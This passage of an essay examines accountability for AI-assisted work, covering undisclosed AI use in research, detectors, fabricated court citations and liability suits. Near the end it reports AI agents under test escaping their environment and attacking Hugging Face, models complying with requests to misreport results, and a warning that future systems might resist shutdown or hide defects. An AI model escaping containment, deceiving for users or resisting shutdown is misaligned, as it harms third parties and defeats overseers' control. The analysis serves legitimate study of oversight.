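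Staiman also owns an editing company, and more and more of its clients ask it to remove signs of AI from their texts. Staiman therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, but also sees authors paying to avoid detection. In Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, the data scientist Alex Glynn calls non-disclosure "a lie", rejecting He and Bu's description of it as a "cautious approach".

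Some authors leave AI use out of their disclosures by mistake. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) describes an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people wrote and generated ideas with or without AI. A week later, many misremembered which ideas and sentences were their own, especially when they had mixed their work with AI's. Remembering is harder for an author who fills in a disclosure form months after starting a paper.

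The fear of being judged is well founded. Schilke and Reimann (2025), cited by He and Bu, ran 13 experiments on professionals such as analysts, professors and managers. People who disclosed AI use were consistently trusted less than those who didn't, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Ahmetoglu and colleagues also cite work by Reif and colleagues, in which employees who got help from AI seemed less competent and less motivated than those helped by people. These experiments mostly concern workplaces, and their participants were not journal editors.

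Evanko and Di Natale found in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* that cancer journals rejected manuscripts before peer review more often when they contained AI-generated text. Editors may penalise AI writing, or these manuscripts may have been weaker.

Schilke and Reimann found that being exposed by someone else costs more trust than disclosing. Let d be the loss from disclosing, e the loss from exposure and p the chance of exposure. An author who cares only about reputation does better by staying silent when:

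p × e < d

If authors lost three times as much trust when their AI use was exposed as when they disclosed it, staying silent would lose them less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure was below one in three. Journals that want honest declarations can raise the chance of exposure, or reduce the trust lost through disclosure by treating declared use more kindly.

### What a better form can change

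Ahmetoglu and colleagues built DAISY, a form that asks authors about their AI use and turns the answers into a disclosure statement. They tested it with 31 academic authors, who each wrote one statement without the form and one with it. The DAISY statements met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness and were on average 127 characters (about 20 words) longer. Authors liked being able to edit the generated text, and they felt no less comfortable with the more detailed statements.

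This supports the idea behind GAIDeT that a list of tasks helps people report more. But everyone in the study had agreed to write a disclosure, so the study can't show whether the form would lead people to disclose AI use they would otherwise have kept quiet about. A more complete statement may also be inaccurate, particularly if the author has forgotten what AI did.

*AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026) argues that disclosure rules encourage "paper compliance", in which authors formally meet a requirement but nobody can check what they did. The simplest example is a vague sentence saying that AI helped with language. A longer account may still be impossible to verify, and authors can also play down some uses while volunteering harmless ones. The paper uses the term "AI Disclosure Integrity Gap" for the difference between declared AI use and AI's real influence on the results.

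The paper's evidence is a review of 80 articles published between 2024 and 2026, of which 14 disclosed AI use. Eight of the 14 statements were vague, five described the use in more detail, and one documented it well enough to allow partial reconstruction. The paper rightly calls this evidence illustrative, because the sample is small and the selection favoured articles likely to involve AI in journals that require disclosure. The review doesn't establish that the other 66 articles used AI, and the gap between disclosed and actual AI influence can't be calculated because the actual influence is unknown.

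Ans, Maggio and colleagues found similar statements in a larger study, *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (2026). They found 51 disclosures in 2,046 articles. The disclosures averaged 43 words, usually named the tool and accepted responsibility, and described the use only in terms such as "editing" or "translation". The researchers suspect that authors have learned to write "safe" disclosures. The insulation analyst could easily write such a disclosure without telling the ministry who chose the forty studies.

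### What reviewers and detectors notice

Invented references are the easiest sign of careless AI use to confirm, because a reviewer only has to look them up. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), about one in 277 papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Evidently, no author, editor or reviewer had checked these references. Reviewers have much less evidence of careless AI use when a paper's references are real.

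Detectors do better on text, at least when it comes from familiar models. Evanko and Di Natale tested one on manuscripts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. It wrongly flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT (0.22%) and flagged 2,749 of 11,959 abstracts from 2024 (23%). At the earlier error rate, only about 26 of the 2024 flags would be false. According to a Nature report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025), the association also found that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although disclosure was compulsory.

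Detectors can fail on text from new models. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on output from each company's earlier models and set them to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts. The detectors still caught more than 85% of rewrites by most new models, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

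Training on every model didn't fully solve the problem. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them flagged it, they caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram flagged just one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A journal can therefore rely more on a good detector's flag than on the absence of one.

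NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used the detector Pangram in 2026 to enforce a rule that people must write position papers substantially themselves. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, the organisers report that Pangram flagged every section in 28.2% of roughly 970 submissions. Because Pangram judges long passages as a whole, they repeated the test with passages of about 100 words, and 12.7% of papers then had at least 90% of their text flagged.

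The organisers rejected 178 submissions without review. For 22 of these, they applied a lower detector-score threshold because the authors had declared no AI use or left out the declaration. The organisers had first tested the detector on various kinds of AI help. It flagged none of the uses they considered permissible, nor any text in which AI had written 20% or less, but they tested only ten samples.

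Even a perfect text detector wouldn't reveal who did the research. *An analysis of AI-generated content*, which applied the NeurIPS method to another set of submissions, notes that Pangram measures writing style, not the use of AI in other phases of the work. A detector could therefore flag an analyst who did all the research and had AI write it up, but miss one who delegated the whole insulation study and rewrote the draft by hand.

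### Papers made by AI and sent to reviewers

The strongest test of whether reviewers notice end-to-end automation is to send them papers that AI produced almost entirely. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI did this at a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Its system, the AI Scientist, received a broad topic, chose hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote the papers. Company staff selected three to submit. The organisers told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions might come from AI, but not which ones.

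One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. Sakana withdrew the successful paper before publication, as agreed. In its own checks, the company found citation errors, including one that credited a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 textbook instead of the researchers who invented it in 1997. Sakana also judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which is more selective than its workshops.

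Two other companies, Intology and Autoscience, got AI-generated papers through workshop reviews at the same conference without telling the organisers in advance. The reviewers had no warning, so these cases are closer to undisclosed automation. Intology later announced that ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main programme, although people had prepared the figures and fixed the formatting.

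These cases show that a paper can pass peer review even if AI made most of the research decisions. They don't show how often reviewers would detect such a paper, because the reviewers were asked to score the papers, not to judge whether AI had produced them. Companies also choose which papers to submit and have an incentive to publicise their successes, so one acceptance in three is not a reliable pass rate. AI has improved greatly since early 2025, so newer systems would probably do better.

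The cases also don't show how many authors secretly submit such papers. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) distinguishes AI that polishes or drafts under a researcher's direction from systems that attempt a whole manuscript, and the detection rates above mix the two. The closest evidence is in *An analysis of AI-generated content*, where solo-authored papers and papers by repeat first authors scored higher than average. NeurIPS also gave extra scrutiny to authors who had submitted several papers alone. These patterns could come from people who generate whole papers with AI, since they need no co-authors and can submit many, or from prolific researchers who use AI to help them write.

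### Better records or responsibility for results

*AI Disclosure Without Accountability* proposes tighter records, so that others can trace how AI contributed instead of relying on the author's summary. NeurIPS has tried something similar, asking for a version history of another 123 submissions that showed each paper before AI edited it, just afterwards and in its final form. Authors had to show that AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. The organisers expect such audit trails to become standard.

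Like TRACE's records, an audit trail can show that someone approved the work but not that they understood it. Authors who intend to deceive can also fabricate earlier drafts, and AI makes that easy. The NeurIPS history covers only the writing, so an author could honestly document every sentence of a paper whose analysis they had never examined.

Staiman advises publishers not to buy detectors. A second Scholarly Kitchen post by Staiman, in February 2026, proposed that policy focus on authors' accountability for reliable results. Publishers would judge whether the work holds up, not which tools produced it. Honest authors would have less to fear from admitting AI use, and publishers could concentrate on checking data and references. A commenter on Staiman's first post suggested that authors submit references in a standard format so that software could confirm they exist. Staiman replied that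 the more serious problems lie in the data and results.

This reply also points to the weakness of judging results alone, which is that somebody has to discover that a result is unreliable. The commenters were already worried about too many weak submissions and too few careful reviewers. The insulation report would look reliable until someone repeated the search, and without disclosure the ministry would have no particular reason to do that.

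## Who bears the consequences when delegated work fails

If another researcher repeated the insulation search and found the missing studies, the ministry would want to know who should bear the consequences of the mistake. English and American courts have held lawyers responsible for citing cases that don't exist. In other fields the answers vary more, and AI companies have so far faced few consequences for mistakes in work that other people signed.

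### False cases in the English courts

The fullest English account is the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). A barrister still in training drafted a housing claim for a small charity, Haringey Law Centre. The draft misstated the law and cited five cases that did not exist. The charity didn't normally check barristers' citations, so nobody noticed until the council's solicitor couldn't find the cases. The charity's paralegal then asked the barrister for copies more than once, but the barrister instead wrote a reply calling the mistakes "cosmetic errors". The supervising solicitor told the paralegal to change "I" to "we" and "me" to "we", then send it.

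A judge ordered the barrister and the charity to pay the council £2,000 each. In June 2025 the High Court referred both the barrister and the solicitor to their regulators. The barrister denied using AI to find the cases, and the court never established where they came from. In the judges' view, the barrister had either invented the cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and either would have been contempt of court. They decided against contempt proceedings, partly because the barrister was so junior and partly because the proceedings couldn't deal with the people who had trained the barrister and assigned the work. The barrister said nobody had checked their written work in the second half of their training, but the barrister's chambers disputed this.

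The court found the paralegal "not at fault in any way". The reply had gone out from the paralegal's email account and at first looked like the paralegal's own work. Notes and emails showed that the paralegal had referred everything upwards and followed instructions, but they came to light only after the client waived confidentiality over the legal team's communications. Without that record, the paralegal, who had the least authority, might have been blamed for a decision that two lawyers had made.

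The court heard a second case, *Al-Haroun*, at the same time. A client claiming £89.4 million had done the legal research with AI tools and other online sources, and the solicitor submitted it unchecked. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One invented decision carried the name of the judge dealing with the application. The client accepted responsibility and tried to clear the solicitor, but the court still referred the solicitor to the regulator. It did not refer a barrister who had seen the papers and advised against the application, reportedly without mentioning the false citations. The barrister might have caught the mistake but had not put the material before the court.

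### Five signatures and no check

Extra signatures on a court filing can do little to keep out false material. Five lawyers signed filings for Lexos Media IP in its patent suit against the retailer Overstock. According to The Law Reporters' *AI-generated ‘Hallucinations’ in Patent Case* (2026), only one of them had used AI and added the false material. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five had broken Rule 11(b), under which a signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the filing's claims.

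The judge released one lawyer from further sanctions and fined the other four a combined $12,000. Reuters' *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026) reports individual fines of $1,000 to $5,000, and Law360's *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.Com, Inc* reports that the judge also referred one lawyer for disciplinary action. The court addressed the problem of many hands by holding each of the five lawyers to the whole duty and then adjusting the penalty, rather than dividing one responsibility among them.

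### A refund and a fatal crash

In consulting, the closest parallel to the insulation report is one Deloitte wrote for Australia's employment department in 2025. The A$440,000 report reviewed a computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. An academic noticed that it cited nonexistent publications, and it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed for the first time that it had used a generative AI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations still stood, though it had reason to doubt the evidence behind them.

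In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not correctly predict the pedestrian's path. The board said the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment and for failing to supervise its drivers, who had worked in pairs until Uber reduced the crew to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, which settled with the pedestrian's family. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

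### Did the penalties reach the people in control?

Whether the people in these cases were moral crumple zones, blamed for what they barely controlled, depends largely on how hard it would have been for them to catch the mistake:

| Case | Who bore a penalty or a referral | Who did not | How hard the mistake was to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ayinde* | The barrister, the solicitor and the charity | The paralegal | Easy: court judgments are free to search online |
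| *Al-Haroun* | The solicitor | The client and the barrister who advised | Easy, for the same reason |
| Lexos | Four of the five lawyers who signed | The fifth, apart from the finding of a breach | Easy for anyone who looked up the cases |
| Deloitte | The firm | The AI supplier | Easy for the references, harder for the analysis |
| Uber | The driver in the criminal courts, and Uber through a settlement | Uber in the criminal courts | Hard: hours of watching a car that rarely needed help |

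The Uber driver is a much better example of a moral crumple zone than the lawyers. The driver was plainly at fault for looking at a phone, but people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had designed a job that was almost entirely watching. The lawyers are poor examples because they chose their tools or their sources, and a few minutes of searching would have exposed the false cases. The trainee barrister is the best example among them, if the account of missing supervision is true.

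When a human and a machine both make mistakes, observers may be inclined to blame the human more. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in cars controlled jointly by a human and a machine. If only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had, they blamed the machine less than when it alone was at fault. Participants judged short written scenarios, whereas a jury hears far more evidence. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the responsibility for a fatal crash to Tesla, whose Autopilot system was in use, and two thirds to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which said it would appeal.

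### Acts that nobody ordered

In each of these cases, a person was supposed to check the work or watch the machine. California is trying to hold a developer responsible for harmful steps that no person approved. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state sued in November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks to hold OpenAI responsible for the attack whether or not anyone told the agents to carry it out. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in an environment with known kinds of weakness and without proper oversight. The state relies on two laws. One prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, which the state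 says include misleading the public about safeguards. The other covers public nuisance, meaning interference with rights a community shares, and allows a court to order a company to remove the danger.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, by Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory, takes a similar view of the same incident without the legal claims. It argues that saying the model went "rogue" misplaces accountability, since the agents kept pursuing the goal they had been given and people had decided how much freedom to give them. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) similarly objects to the word "autonomous", which can make a failure look explained before anyone has asked who set the permissions. However, it also argues that no single actor controls every link between an AI system's training and the harm. A court could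 accept both points, because California doesn't have to show that OpenAI controlled every step, only that it created a danger it should have foreseen and prevented.

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who responded that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI takes such misbehaviour seriously and will keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the industry. Because other labs have the same problem, a court might conclude that no known precaution would have been enough. But this could also help the state, because a danger the whole industry has identified is hard to call unforeseeable.

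In its suit against OpenAI, California seeks repayment of any money improperly obtained, surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and court orders, which could matter more than the money. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), so the total would depend heavily on what the court counts as a violation. An American appeals court fined a lawyer the same amount over one AI-drafted brief.

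### What suppliers and insurers pay

Florida had gone further in June with a suit over ChatGPT that pleads both negligence and strict liability and names OpenAI's chief executive personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Under strict liability, a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* compares these suits to the opioid litigation, in which courts held drug companies liable for how they marketed their products and for failing to warn of known risks.

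Neither theory would help the housing ministry much. Both suits concern danger to the public, whereas the ministry's loss came from relying on a bad report. Its claim would be against the analyst, under their contract. The analyst could try to recover the money from the AI supplier, but suppliers usually tell users in their standard terms to check the output, and they limit what users can claim. A liability firebreak that made the supplier liable for everything further down the delegation chain would change this, but only if suppliers agreed to it or a law required it.

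Medsker and Virmani note that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. But a revised directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. Only individuals can claim, so a ministry that cancelled a good grant programme because of a faulty AI-assisted report could not claim compensation under it.

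Insurance spreads some of the cost. A professional's indemnity policy generally covers clients' losses from negligent work, but not fines or the cost of a damaged reputation. Insurers are still deciding how much AI risk to cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI claims to general business policies, while some London insurers sell policies specifically for losses from AI mistakes. An insurer that covers AI-assisted work has reason to ask how the firm checks it, and could charge less to a firm with good records. That would put pressure on the firm, which sets the workload, as well as on the person who signs.

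### Vague instructions and dishonest results

Someone who signs delegated work can also gain from misconduct they never asked for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether the way people give instructions makes this more likely (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025). Participants rolled a die ten times in private and received between one and six US cents for each roll, depending on the number reported. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others delegated the reports to a machine by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing one of three sets of example data to train it on, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

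The first experiment had 597 participants. In the second, with 801, people in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were nearly the same:

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest | Share honest if people had chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% | Not applicable |
| By writing explicit rules | About 75% | Close to 0% |
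| By choosing training data | About 50% | 33% (one option in three) |
| By setting a broad goal | About 15% | 14% (one setting in seven) |

The last column, calculated from the number of options, calls for some caution. Any setting below full accuracy on the dial counted as cheating, so people who set it at random would have been counted as dishonest six times out of seven. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. Their explanation is that a broad goal lets people profit from a lie without spelling it out, which spares them from seeing themselves as liars.

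Every group delegated the same ten reports, so the experiments varied the precision of the instructions, not the amount of work delegated. In practice, people who delegate more work tend to give less precise instructions, because they can't specify every choice in a whole report. An insulation analyst who hopes the grants worked would have to be fairly brazen to write "leave out the studies that found no savings". Asking for "a convincing report on the benefits of the grants" is much easier and might have the same effect.

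When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as the analyst would, the difference was smaller. Only about a quarter of the 390 participants' instructions asked for some cheating by their own account, and they asked machines for it no more often than they asked people. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully, even though they earned more by complying. In the working-paper version, Köbis and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of such requests and that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of each user's instructions reduced compliance most, while a general reminder about honesty reduced it less. All four models are now old, and newer ones might refuse more often. Still, a human assistant who refuses to cheat protects both the person who signs and the public, and delegating to AI may remove that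 protection.

### Does strict accountability make people check?

The strongest argument for holding the signer fully accountable is that it gives them a reason to check the work. It also saves courts from working out which mistakes came from the software. The High Court didn't need to decide whether the barrister in *Ayinde* had used AI, because the duty to check was the same either way. After the case, the charity's solicitor told all colleagues to verify every citation a barrister gives them.

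Experiments give this defence some support. In *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), people did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), a study of professional pilots, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but those who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Perhaps professionals are so used to being accountable that another reminder changes little. What people must answer for seems to matter, and a general statement of responsibility may do less than knowing that someone will ask about a particular decision.

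Penalties have not stopped lawyers from filing AI work they haven't checked. American lawyers made international news in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and in February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) was still dealing with a lawyer who had used AI for much or all of a brief without verifying it. The High Court of Justice concluded that publishing guidance alone was not enough, and warned that in future cases it would ask whether managing partners and heads of chambers had taken practical steps. Continued offences don't prove that penalties fail, since far more lawyers now use AI and nobody knows how many check their citations because of these cases.

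Penalties also work better on some mistakes than on others. Suppose *q* is the chance that skipping a check leads to a penalty, *L* is the loss the penalty causes and *c* is the cost of checking. For someone who thinks only of their own interests, checking pays when:

*q* × *L* > *c*

Looking up five citations might take a lawyer 25 minutes, which costs about £60 at £150 an hour. With a £2,000 penalty, checking pays if the chance of being caught is above 3%, and in court an opponent has a strong reason to look for mistakes. Repeating the insulation search might take the analyst 30 hours, which costs £1,500 at £50 an hour. If the analyst stands to lose a £5,000 contract, checking pays only if the chance of being caught is above 30%, and the ministry is unlikely to look. Accountability therefore gives people the least incentive to do the checks that cost the most and are easiest to skip unnoticed.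 A larger penalty would help in theory, but it would also give people more reason to hide what they had done.

Some courts consider a lawyer's candor when deciding how to respond to a mistake. The Fifth Circuit imposed its $2,500 fine partly because the lawyer had not been forthcoming when the court asked what had happened. English judges consider whether a lawyer gives an immediate, full and truthful explanation, which at least rewards admitting a mistake after it has been discovered.

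The threat of a penalty cannot deter the AI systems that do the work today. DeBardeleben considers whether future systems might care enough about their own survival or reputation for penalties to deter them, and warns that such systems might also resist being shut down or conceal their defects. For now, *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* argues, liability has to lead to limits on what the agent may do and to independent checks before it acts, because otherwise it applies mainly after the damage is done. The analyst can decide to check more, but only the firm or the ministry can pay for the 30 hours of checking.
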